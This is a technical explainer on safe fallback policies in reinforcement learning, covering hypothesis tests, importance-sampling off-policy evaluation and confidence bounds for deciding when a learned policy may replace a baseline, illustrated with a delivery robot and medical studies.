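# Safe fallback policies in reinforcement learning: using statistical tests to choose between a learned policy and a default

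## The learned policy, the baseline and the switch between them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow its actions. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Often a policy is already in use when training begins, such as a controller that engineers wrote by hand, the established practice of a hospital's doctors, or last year's trained model. Training then produces a new policy, which may or may not be better. A safe fallback scheme keeps the existing policy, called the baseline, in control unless there is enough evidence, at an error rate fixed in advance, that the learned policy performs better.

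### States, actions, rewards and returns

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a town. Its state is its position, its battery charge and anything else that affects what happens next. Its actions include driving on, turning and waiting. Each action takes the robot to a new state and brings a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. An episode is one complete run, which here is one delivery.

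The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This assumption rarely holds exactly for what a robot can observe, because real sensors miss things. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation on testing new policies before anyone uses them, therefore uses a more general model in which the agent receives only an observation of the state.

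The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Thomas rescales this sum so that every return falls between 0 and 1, by subtracting the lowest possible total and dividing by the distance from the lowest to the highest. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, earns 100 points on delivery and gives up after 100 steps, with γ = 1. The worst total is −100, and 100 is a safe upper limit. A delivery that takes 40 steps has a total of 60 and scores (60 + 100)/200 = 0.8. A failed delivery scores 0.

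The expected return of a policy π, written ρ(π), is its average score over all possible episodes. The robot's baseline delivers three parcels in four and takes 40 steps for each delivery, so its expected return is 0.60. The learned policy has an expected return of 0.65, but nobody in the town knows this.

Scores on single deliveries vary far more than the gap between those two averages. Suppose both policies make the same delivery under the same conditions, and we subtract the baseline's score from the learned policy's. Over many such pairs, the difference has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so one pair gives almost no information about which policy is better. Even the average of 100 independent pairs has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so there is still about a 16% chance that the better policy will look worse.

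Regret is the reward lost compared with using the best available policy throughout. If these two policies are the only ones available, each delivery under the baseline adds 0.05 to the expected regret.

### Why the learned policy may be the worse one

A policy trained on limited data often fails to beat the rule it is meant to replace. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner gets a fixed record of what an earlier policy did and cannot try anything out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 result in which standard algorithms trained only on such a record did worse than the policy that had collected it, even when that policy was half-trained and mediocre.

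Value-based reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the return that should follow each action, then pick the action with the highest estimate. This favors actions whose estimates are too high by chance. If each Xₐ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the value of action a, then E[max Xₐ] ≥ max E[Xₐ], so the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the best true value, and usually higher.

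In a small example from Murphy, going right from the starting state ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with many possible actions, whose rewards follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so going left is the worse choice. But if there are ten actions and the learner has tried each of them once, the highest of the ten observed rewards will average about +1.4, so the learner goes left.

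These errors also spread. Many algorithms compute a state's value partly from the estimated values of later states, so overestimating one state raises the estimates for every state that leads to it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same process for actions that rarely appear in the data, whose values must be extrapolated. An agent that can try such an action soon finds that it is worse than estimated, but an agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot correct the error this way. If the robot's records include three trips through the park, all lucky, the learned policy may send every parcel through the park.

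Even perfect estimates give no protection if the environment changes. Thomas mentions a robot that has worn down since its data were collected, and a medical policy based on records from before a bacterium became resistant to one of the drugs. His guarantees assume that the environment stays the same from one episode to the next. He doubts that any method can avoid some such assumption, since past data can guide future decisions only if the future resembles the past.

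A bad replacement can also stay in use for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that most learned policies in practical use run on many devices at once, and that their makers cannot patch these devices quickly. In crop management or clinical testing, years may pass before anyone can judge the outcome.

### The null hypothesis and the two errors

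A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. For the deployment test the two competing claims are:

- H₀ (null): ρ(learned) ≤ ρ(baseline)
- H₁ (alternative): ρ(learned) > ρ(baseline)

The learned policy gets control only if the data justify rejecting H₀. Adopting a learned policy that is no better than the baseline is a false deployment, or type I error. Keeping the baseline when the learned policy is better is a missed improvement, or type II error.

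Whoever runs the test sets the maximum probability of a false deployment, δ, in advance, often at 0.05. The probability of a missed improvement then depends on the amount of data, the noise and the size of the true gain, and it can be large. With 100 pairs of deliveries and δ = 0.05, a standard test would keep the robot's baseline about three times in four, even though the learned policy is better.

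A failed test means that nobody has shown an improvement. It does not mean that the baseline is better, and in most of the robot's trials that conclusion would be wrong. Thomas's algorithms return "No Solution Found" in this case, which is about right because more data might change the result.

It is just as easy to read too much into a pass. Thomas calls an algorithm safe if

Pr(it returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ₋) < δ,

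where ρ₋ is the level of performance that the user demands, for instance the baseline's. This limits how often the whole procedure ends in a bad adoption. It does not make a policy that has passed good with probability 95%. Thomas's counterexample is a user who sets ρ₋ higher than any policy can reach. Every policy that the algorithm returns is then a bad one, yet if it returns one in fewer than 5% of cases, it still meets the definition.

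An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the guarantee, so a safe algorithm should be judged by how often it finds a good policy as well. On a benchmark called mountain car, Thomas's algorithms returned a policy in every trial once they had 5,000 recorded episodes. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, measure both a mistake rate, for policies worse than the baseline, and an improvement rate, for policies strictly better. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions with δ = 0.05, their procedure kept the type I error at or below 5%. The data were synthetic and met the method's assumptions, so the result confirms the statistics but is weaker evidence about real-world use, where those assumptions may not hold.

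Safe fallback methods compare the learned policy with the baseline, rather than with the best possible policy, mostly because showing an improvement over the baseline takes far less data. Thomas cites an algorithm that guarantees near-optimal performance but needs roughly 10¹⁷ time steps on a toy problem, a small grid that an agent must cross. His own methods find a high-confidence improvement on a similar grid after about 10³ time steps. The two guarantees differ in kind, since his methods don't promise to find an improvement, but the difference in data makes his the practical choice for a real robot.

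Some definitions relax the comparison further. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) requires only that, with probability above 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return be no more than ζ below the old one's. With ζ = 0.02, a robot policy that averages 0.59 could acceptably replace one that averages 0.60, although adopting it would be a false deployment under the null hypothesis above.

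### What the scheme assumes about the baseline

The baseline must itself be acceptable, because the test limits only the risk of doing worse than it. If the baseline is dangerous, a policy that passes may be dangerous too. The test also compares policies only by the chosen score. If the robot's rewards don't account for scratched cars, a learned policy that saves time by scraping past them can pass even when the test works correctly. Thomas treats this as a separate safety problem and says he knows of no specific solution beyond adjusting the reward by trial and error.

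The baseline must also remain available. Someone has to keep the old controller installed, compatible with the current hardware and ready to run. If the baseline is human judgement, the people have to stay in practice. The baseline must also still perform acceptably under current conditions, since one that averaged 0.60 on new wheels may average less on worn ones.

Methods require different information about the baseline. Thomas's test requires a number to beat, such as the 0.60 from the robot's long service record. Laroche and colleagues need the baseline policy itself, because their method copies its action probabilities. They consider this the more natural requirement, given that the aim is to improve an existing policy. A hand-written controller meets it more easily than a doctor's judgement does, although *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)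 notes that one can estimate an unknown baseline from the dataset. If the number to beat is itself an estimate, the test should account for its error. Paired episodes do this by measuring the difference between the two policies directly.

### Four moments for handing over control

The robot's operators can make the switch **once, before deployment**. They collect a fixed set of deliveries, train on one part and test on the other. They need separate test data because a policy chosen for its high score on some data will look good on those data, for the same reason the lucky action did in Murphy's example. Sawarni and colleagues then compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's improvement over the baseline and adopt the policy if the bound is above zero. If the robot's learned policy passes, it takes over every delivery. If it fails, the robot keeps using the baseline.

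Operators can also test **repeatedly during learning**. They use each month's deliveries to train a new candidate, and the policy they deploy after the test collects the next month's data. Thomas's algorithm Daedalus works this way. A policy that narrowly fails in March can pass in June with more data, so operators miss fewer improvements. But each test adds another chance of a false deployment, so the δ of a single test no longer describes the risk of the whole series.

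A third possibility is to divide control **state by state**. If the robot has crossed the market square 2,000 times and the ferry ramp only three times, it seems wasteful to refuse the learned policy in both places and reckless to trust it in both. The method of Laroche and colleagues counts how often each combination of state and action occurs in the data. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the baseline does, and training can redistribute only the remaining probability. The switch depends on these counts and requires no test of overall performance. Sawarni and colleagues combine state-by-state control with an overall test. Their learner abstains where nearly equally good policies disagree, the baseline acts in those cases, and the resulting mixture has to pass a test as a whole.

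Finally, control can pass from one policy to the other **during operation**. Suppose the learned policy passed its test in spring, but wear on the robot's wheels has since lowered its average from 0.65 to 0.55. The baseline, which drives more slowly, still averages 0.60. The burden of proof is now reversed because the learned policy is in control, so switching back requires evidence that it has become worse. Thomas suggests a cautious version of this for the first weeks, in which a new policy serves a small share of users or runs for a short time and is kept or withdrawn based on its observed returns. Averages take many deliveries to change, so a robot about to roll off a kerb needs a faster safeguard, such as a shield, which blocks a single action that a model of the environment marks as unsafe.

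## Estimating how well an untried policy would perform

Before the learned policy makes any deliveries, the robot's operators have only records of deliveries made under the baseline. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Averaging the recorded returns gives only the baseline's own average, 0.60. But the records may well include the kinds of delivery the learned policy would make, in the wrong proportions, which importance sampling corrects.

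### Reweighting recorded episodes

Take a single decision first. The baseline sends half its parcels by the main road and half through the park. The learned policy would send 90% by road and 10% through the park. Suppose road trips score 0.8 and park trips 0.3. The records hold too few road trips for our purpose, so we count each one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each park trip 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times:

½ × 1.8 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.75

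The learned policy would average the same, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and nobody had to run it.

With more than one decision, the ratios multiply. The probability of a whole episode is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action in its state, times the probability of each next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy. If we divide the episode's probability under the learned policy by its probability under the baseline, everything about the town cancels and leaves the importance weight

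w = ∏ₜ π_learned(aₜ | sₜ) / π_baseline(aₜ | sₜ)

So the operators need no model of traffic or weather. They multiply each recorded return G by its weight and average the results. Writing P(h) for the probability of an episode h, the expected value of this estimate is

Σ P_baseline(h) × [P_learned(h) / P_baseline(h)] × G(h) = Σ P_learned(h) × G(h) = ρ(learned)

which makes it unbiased: across many possible datasets it is right on average.

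The cancellation fails for episodes that the baseline never produces. If the baseline never takes the ferry and the learned policy sometimes would, the records contain no ferry trips to reweight. The estimate then counts those trips as if they had all scored zero. Because returns lie between 0 and 1, this can only lower its expected value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, use this to show that their lower bound stays valid when coverage is missing. Missing coverage may therefore cause the operators to overlook a good policy, but it doesn't lead them to adopt a bad one.

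If a hand-written controller always takes the same action in a given state, its records contain no data on any other action in that state. The operators would have to make the controller vary its choices a little before they could use importance sampling.

Analysts also need to know how likely the baseline was to choose each action. They can look up these probabilities for a controller but have to estimate them for doctors, and small errors matter. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated inventory problem whose baseline chose uniformly among eleven actions, so each had a probability of about 0.09. With the correct probabilities, one of the paper's methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true value in 96% of 50 trials. Shifting the assumed probabilities by 0.01 reduced this coverage to 90%, and shifting them by 0.02 reduced it to 82%.

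### How the variance grows

An unbiased estimate can still be useless. Suppose an episode has ten decisions, and at each one the baseline chooses 50/50 and the learned policy 90/10, as before. The weights average 1, so their mean square shows how widely they spread. For one step it is

½ × 1.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 1.64

and over ten steps it is 1.64¹⁰ ≈ 141. If all the weights were equal it would be 1. As a rule of thumb, n reweighted episodes carry as much information as n/141 episodes from the learned policy itself, so 1,000 recorded episodes are worth about 7.

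This happens because the two policies mostly produce different episodes. The learned policy takes its preferred action all ten times in 35% of its episodes. The baseline does so in about one episode out of 1,024, and each such episode gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357. A typical baseline episode, with five choices of each kind, has a weight of 0.006. We should therefore expect 1,000 records to contain about one episode that represents more than a third of what the learned policy does, and there is a 38% chance that they contain none.

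Doubling the number of decisions squares the number of recorded episodes needed to match one episode of the learned policy. That number is about 20,000 for twenty such decisions and about 390 million for forty, the length of a normal delivery. Steps at which both policies assign the same probabilities don't add to it, because their ratio is 1, so a learned policy that stays close to the baseline is much easier to evaluate. If it departs from the baseline at just three junctions, the mean squared weight is 4.4, and 1,000 recorded deliveries are about as informative as 227 made with the learned policy.

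Thomas ran importance sampling on half a million episodes of a small grid task, in which the baseline moved at random for up to 100 steps. About 70% of the weighted returns were practically zero. The largest was 68, though the largest possible was around 10⁶⁰. The average was still 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimals. The method works with this much data, but with only a handful of episodes it would usually give an estimate that was far too low and, very occasionally, one that was vastly too high.

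Analysts check for this with the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) explains as the number of evenly weighted observations that would give an average with the same variance. It is a useful alarm, but a high value is weak reassurance. In the ten-step example, a dataset with one of the 357-weight episodes has an effective sample size of about 7. Take that episode away and the figure rises to about 26, although the data have become less informative about the learned policy.

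### Weighted, per-decision and doubly robust estimates

**Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result is a weighted average of returns that occurred, so it stays between 0 and 1 and varies much less, but it is biased. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, which on average equals the baseline's performance. The bias fades as data accumulate, but until then it tends to make a better policy look less good and a worse one less bad. This is a milder problem for a comparison with the baseline, because the bias pulls the estimate toward the baseline's performance but not past it. Missing coverage is more worrying, because dividing by the sum of the weights amounts to assuming that the ferry trips nobody recorded would have gone as well as the recorded ones.

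**Per-decision importance sampling** gives each reward its own weight, the product of the ratios up to that step. Later actions can't affect an earlier reward, so leaving out their ratios removes noise and adds no bias. This helps less with later rewards. The robot's penalty for its third step needs only three ratios, but its 100 points for delivery come at the end and are weighted by the whole product. If the only reward comes at the end, as in many medical datasets, the method is identical to ordinary importance sampling. Negative rewards can make the estimate negative, which breaks a condition of the exact bound described below. Thomas derives a normalized version that avoids this and remains unbiased.

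A cruder fix is to cap the weights. Mandyam and colleagues cap them at √n, which has good large-sample properties, but they leave the resulting bias out of their theory, and it can be large. In the ten-step example with 1,000 episodes, the cap is about 32, and if every episode had the same return, the expected estimate would be 40% below the true value.

**Doubly robust estimation** combines the weights with a model. From the data the analyst fits Q̂(s, a), a prediction of the return that follows if the robot takes action a in state s and the learned policy acts from then on. V̂(s) is the average of these predictions over the learned policy's own choice of action. The estimate for one episode is

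V̂(s₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ wₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where wₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The first term is the model's guess. Each bracket is the amount by which the model was wrong at one step, and the weights turn these errors into a correction.

In the one-decision example, suppose the model predicts 0.7 for the road instead of 0.8, and correctly predicts 0.3 for the park. The model alone gives the learned policy a value of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Half the recorded trips went by road. These trips beat the prediction by 0.1 and have a weight of 1.8, so the correction is ½ × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.09. Adding this to the model's estimate gives 0.75, the policy's true value.

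The doubly robust estimator is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct. If the weights are correct, the correction removes the model's error on average. If the model is correct, its errors average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. A good model also reduces the variance, because the large weights then multiply only small errors. But if both are wrong, the estimate can be biased, and a bad model combined with very large weights can make it noisier than plain importance sampling.

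### Three lower bounds

A deployment decision needs a lower bound on the learned policy's true performance that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, not just an estimate. The weighted returns X₁, …, Xₙ are nonnegative and have mean ρ(learned), but occasionally one is very large.

Hoeffding's inequality, the best-known tool for computing a lower bound on a policy's expected return, subtracts from the average a margin proportional to the largest value that could occur. When Thomas and colleagues tested it on 100,000 recorded episodes of the mountain car benchmark, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and never exceeded about 316, but their theoretical maximum was over a billion. The inequality therefore gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that can't be below 0.

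Their own solution is to **truncate the returns**. They choose a threshold c and replace every larger value by c, so that Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Lowering some of the values can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the mean of the Y's is also a lower bound on the mean of the X's. Since the Y's lie between 0 and c, an empirical Bernstein inequality applies, which uses the observed variance V of the Y's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

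ρ(learned) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ is their average. A high threshold inflates the last two terms, and a low one throws away too much of Ȳ. The threshold must not depend on the data in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the episodes to choose it and compute the bound from the rest. On mountain car this gave 0.154.

The weights can still keep the bound far below the policy's true performance. In the ten-step example with 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, if every episode scores exactly 0.65, the weights are the only source of noise. The best threshold is about 3. With that threshold, a typical dataset gives a truncated average of 0.20, penalties of 0.06 and 0.03, and a lower bound of about 0.12. Raising the bound to 0.60 would take roughly 250,000 episodes.

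Some organizations have that much data. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of a large company's website, where a policy chose which advertisements to show over 20 steps. They needed about two million episodes to establish at 95% confidence that a new policy, with a true value of 0.086 clicks per episode, beat the old one, with 0.0765. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that many episodes in days. A delivery robot would wear out before completing them, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) raises the same objection to using exact bounds in robotics generally.

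**Student's t** gives a simpler bound:

X̄ − t × s/√n

where X̄ is the average of the weighted returns, s is their standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 for large n and δ = 0.05. It assumes that the average X̄ would follow a normal distribution if we collected the dataset again and again. This becomes true as n grows, but slowly when the weights are extreme. With long right tails the error is usually on the cautious side. Suppose one huge value x dominates the data. It adds x/n to the average, but also about x/n to the standard error, which the formula multiplies by 1.65 and subtracts. So a freakishly lucky episode drags the bound down.

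**The bootstrap** tries to learn the distribution of the average from the data. The analyst draws n values at random from the X's, with replacement, records their mean, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The simplest lower bound is the 5th percentile of those means. The bias-corrected and accelerated version (BCa) moves the percentile to

Φ( z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its 1 − δ quantile. The correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled means that fall below the original one, and a measures skewness. With both at zero the formula returns the 5th percentile. The bootstrap also works with weighted importance sampling, since the analyst can recompute any estimate on each resample. It can't, however, resample an episode that never occurred. In the 38% of datasets without a 357-weight episode, every resample lacks it too.

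### Exact and approximate guarantees

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared the three bounds on simulated samples of between 20 and 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50. Over 100,000 trials, they counted how often each 95% lower bound exceeded the true mean of 100. A correct method may make this error in up to 5% of trials.

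The truncated inequality never erred, which means that its bound was lower than it needed to be. An overly low bound makes it harder for a good policy to pass. The t bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout. When Thomas repeated the simulation with a million trials and samples as small as 5, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

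The simulation was also an easy test. Its gamma distribution was meant to resemble importance-weighted returns, but the distribution's mean square is only 1.5 times its squared mean, compared with 141 times in the ten-step example. The results support the t bound and the bootstrap for moderately skewed data, but there is little reason to expect equally good percentages for long episodes with very different policies.

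Only the truncated inequality gives an exact guarantee. It holds for every sample size and every distribution of returns, as long as the episodes are independent, the baseline's probabilities are right and the environment doesn't change. The other two are approximate, because they add an assumption that is false for any finite dataset, and their real error rate can exceed δ. An algorithm that uses the exact bound is safe in the sense defined earlier, while Thomas and colleagues call one that uses the t bound or the bootstrap "semi-safe". (How such an algorithm chooses and tests its candidate is the subject of the next section.)

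One argument for the approximate bounds is that medical researchers routinely rely on the bootstrap, but this shows only that the method is popular. A better argument is that the environment is never perfectly stable, so with thousands of episodes, assuming that the average is normally distributed may introduce less error than assuming that the environment is stable. This seems fair when the weights are moderate. When a few episodes hold most of the weight, thousands of episodes can be equivalent to only seven observations, which is too few to trust a normal approximation.

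All of these bounds also assume that the analyst checks the data only once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Bounds that stay valid when the analyst checks repeatedly as data arrive must be constructed differently.

### Long episodes and real patients

Recent tests on hospital data produced some intervals that were too wide to use and others that were narrow but wrong. Mandyam and colleagues used records of intensive-care patients who received lower doses of potassium to predict the results of a higher-dose strategy. They then compared the prediction with 0.746, the value observed in patients who had received the higher doses. The importance-sampling interval contained this value but was 1.19 wide, too wide to rule out much. A doubly robust interval was more than 10²¹ wide because the model behind it was poor. When the researchers added uncorrected synthetic episodes from a generative model,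 the interval shrank to 0.008 and did not contain the observed value. Their own method, which corrects the synthetic episodes against real ones, contained the value in 98% of 50 repetitions, but its intervals were about as wide as those from importance sampling.

Short episodes do not guarantee better data. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug choices after a stroke, with two decisions per patient and 44,894 patients. The effective sample size was 94, or 0.21% of the patients, compared with a common rule of thumb of 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Each weight is a product of two ratios, one per decision, so a weight this large requires that some treatment a doctor actually gave had an estimated probability below one in 30 million. No dataset of this size can support such an estimate, so the weight reflects the fitted model of the doctors more than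 the patient.

Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q evaluation, which uses a model like Q̂ and no weights. It estimated a small gain over the doctors of 0.0069 (p = 0.048), which rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration. But the reward was mostly the patient's condition after three months, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. When Rhee adjusted both parts of the reward by subtracting the outcome predicted from the patient's initial condition, the gain dropped to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). More patients would not have exposed the problem, because a confidence interval measures noise in the data and this error was in what the reward measured.

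Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, studied longer episodes, with a decision every four hours. They used a weighted doubly robust estimate with each step's ratio capped at 20, and report that their policy outperforms the clinicians by 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the clinicians' estimated behavior, and the cap changed a large share of the ratios. When a few patients receive most of the weight, the estimate depends heavily on the fitted model. The bootstrap held that model fixed, so the interval omits the uncertainty from fitting it. Pei and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for a prospective trial. A deployment test should not treat an interval like this as providing 95% confidence.

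Other researchers limit what they try to estimate. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coaching chatbot one turn at a time and doesn't claim to estimate long-run value without bias. This keeps the weights small but misses any effect that advice in one turn has on later turns. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) reweights short segments of an episode and notes that longer segments make the weights harder to estimate, which makes the intervals less reliable. These intervals predict the return of a single episode rather than bound the average return.

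If coverage is poor, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) advises against deployment until more data are available. Another option is to change the candidate policy. At a second hospital site, Pei and colleagues mixed their policy with the clinicians' estimated behavior and reduced their policy's share until the data could support an evaluation. They required an effective sample size of at least 10% of the validation patients at every time step, and allowed no single patient more than 10% of the total weight. Mixing made the estimate more trustworthy but kept the policy closer to what clinicians already did. Its estimated gain was smaller than at the first site, and the interval for the difference between its performance and the clinicians' included zero.

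## The test that decides whether to deploy

The operators deploy the learned policy only if the lower confidence bound on its performance is at least as high as the baseline's performance. The bound is valid when they choose the policy without looking at the data used to compute the bound. But they have only one set of records, and they need it both to find a promising policy and to test it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas et al., 2015) gives a procedure for doing both.

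### One candidate, one test

The user supplies the recorded episodes, the performance level ρ₋ that a new policy must reach, and the permitted error probability δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set.
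4. If the bound is at least ρ₋, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in control.

With 1,000 recorded deliveries, the robot's operators would train on 200 and test on 800.

The operators need separate data for the search and the test because searching through many policies amounts to running many tests. Suppose the search covered only two policies and tested both on all the data. Each could pass wrongly with probability up to δ, so the chance that at least one does could reach 2δ. A real search compares thousands of policies, and the winner's high estimate is probably due partly to luck. That luck doesn't carry over to the test set, because the test episodes had no influence on the choice of candidate. The rate of false deployments therefore stays at or below δ however the operators search, though a poor search method wastes data.

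Splitting the data weakens the test only slightly. The t bound subtracts a margin about 12% wider with four fifths of the data than with all of it. The split hurts the search more, because it leaves only 200 deliveries to learn from.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm could supply the candidate in step 2, but Thomas and colleagues design their search around the test the candidate will face. For each policy considered, they use the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set will give. For the t bound, they take the average and standard deviation from the training set but divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of test episodes. The robot's operators would divide by √800, even though their average comes from 200 deliveries. If the predicted bound reaches ρ₋, the policy's rating is its estimated performance. Otherwise, its rating is the predicted bound.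 The candidate is the policy with the highest rating, so the search picks the best of the policies that look likely to pass or, if there are none, the one predicted to come closest.

### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

When the training set is small, the same kind of luck makes these predictions too optimistic, and the search finds a candidate that seems certain to pass and then fails. The 2015 paper's remedy is to search only among mixtures of a new policy π and the baseline:

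μ(a | s) = α π(a | s) + (1 − α) π_baseline(a | s)

where α lies between 0 and 1. If the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, every mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. This limits how far the search can follow noise in the training data.

Mixing also makes the test easier to pass, because it keeps the importance weights small. In the ten-step example, the baseline chooses 50/50 at each step and the learned policy 90/10, so a mixture with α = 0.5 chooses 70/30. The mean squared weight falls from 141 to 4.4. Suppose the learned policy would score 0.65, the mixture 0.625 and the baseline 0.60, and the weights are the only source of noise. An even chance of passing the t test then takes about 64,000 test episodes for the learned policy and about 5,800 for the mixture, which has half the gain over the baseline.

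Thomas and colleagues choose α by cross-validation. They divide the training set into as many as 20 parts. For a given α, they search for the best mixture on all the parts but one, rate it on the part they left out, and repeat this for each part. They then take the α with the best average rating and run a final search on the whole training set to produce the candidate, still without using the test set.

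### Results on small simulated tasks

The main experiment used mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Thomas and colleagues ran 100 trials at each data size, with δ = 0.05 and ρ₋ set to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. The exact bound never led to a change of policy with 50 episodes, but it produced improvements with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation was used. The t bound needed less data than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the least.

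The paper's most striking results come from a version of the algorithm that repeats the whole cycle as new episodes arrive (a later section covers the problems this repetition causes). With the bootstrap, this version could establish an improvement on mountain car from as few as 50 episodes, the size of the first batch. It wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car with all three bounds, although δ permitted 5%. It made no such errors on a 4 × 4 grid or on a simulated advertising task built from a company's data.

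These low error rates are weaker evidence for the test than they seem. A false deployment requires a candidate that is no better than the baseline, and on mountain car the search soon found much better policies. If bad candidates rarely reach the test, errors will be rare even when the test is poor. The advertising task had only ten trials, and zero errors in ten is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% per trial. Mountain car is also a tiny problem, with only a position and a speed as its state, so its 900 or 50 episodes are a poor guide to how many a delivery robot would need.

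### What the candidate has to beat

The null hypothesis ρ(learned) ≤ ρ(baseline) contains two unknown numbers, but the 2015 experiments replaced the baseline's value with an estimate and treated it as exact. This does little harm when the estimate comes from a long service record. After 10,000 deliveries, for example, the standard error of the robot's baseline average is only about 0.0035. But if the baseline's estimate is as noisy as the candidate's and independent of it, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% will adopt a policy that is only as good as the baseline about 12% of the time. This problem doesn't arise if ρ₋ is a fixed requirement instead of an estimate, such as a score of 0.60 that the robot's owners have promised their customers.

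*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents SEA, an algorithm for tasks with one decision per episode, such as ranking web search results. SEA computes a confidence interval for each policy's performance and deploys a new policy when its lower bound reaches the upper bound for the policy in use. It can deploy a worse policy only if one of these two bounds fails. Each fails with probability at most δ, so the risk at any one check is at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, each bound holds with at least 95% probability, but the guarantee for the check is only 90%.

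Even that figure needs a caveat, because its proof relies on a theorem about the bounds for a given policy, while SEA trains the new policy and computes its bound on the same log. SEA therefore still has the selection problem that data splitting removes.

In simulations built from labelled datasets, SEA never fell below the baseline, but its caution sometimes made it miss improvements. When the simulated clicks on search results were almost random, SEA kept the old ranking on all three datasets. This was the right choice on one dataset, where a learner without safeguards dropped below the baseline, but on the other two the same learner found improvements.

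Jagerman and colleagues also tried a variant with no bounds, which deploys the new policy as soon as its estimate exceeds the baseline's. This variant deployed earlier than SEA and was also safe in every experiment. On one classification task with accurate feedback, it had earned 2,087 more than the baseline after 10,000 decisions, compared with SEA's 1,721. However, the researchers had deliberately weakened the baselines by training them on 1% of the data or less, so most further learning was likely to improve on them. The results therefore don't show that the bounds are unnecessary.

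A better test uses one interval for the difference between the two policies. In the robot's single decision, the baseline chooses the road and the park equally often, and the learned policy chooses the road 90% of the time. A road trip scores 0.8 and has a weight of 1.8, so it adds 1.44 to the sum used to estimate the learned policy's score and 0.8 to the baseline's sum. A park trip adds 0.06 to the learned policy's sum and 0.3 to the baseline's. If the records happen to contain too many road trips, both estimates are too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the error. The standard deviation per record is 0.69 for the learned policy and 0.25 for the baseline, but only 0.44 for the difference.

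The true gap between the policies is 0.20. With 100 records and 95% bounds, the observed gap must exceed these margins:

| Rule for deployment | Baseline's uncertainty | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's lower bound reaches a fixed estimate of the baseline | Ignored | 0.114 |
| Candidate's lower bound reaches the baseline's upper bound | Counted in full | 0.155 |
| Lower bound on the difference is above zero | Counted after shared errors cancel | 0.073 |

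The interval for the difference accounts for the baseline's uncertainty and still has the most power. The operators would need more than four times as many records to get the same margin from separate intervals.

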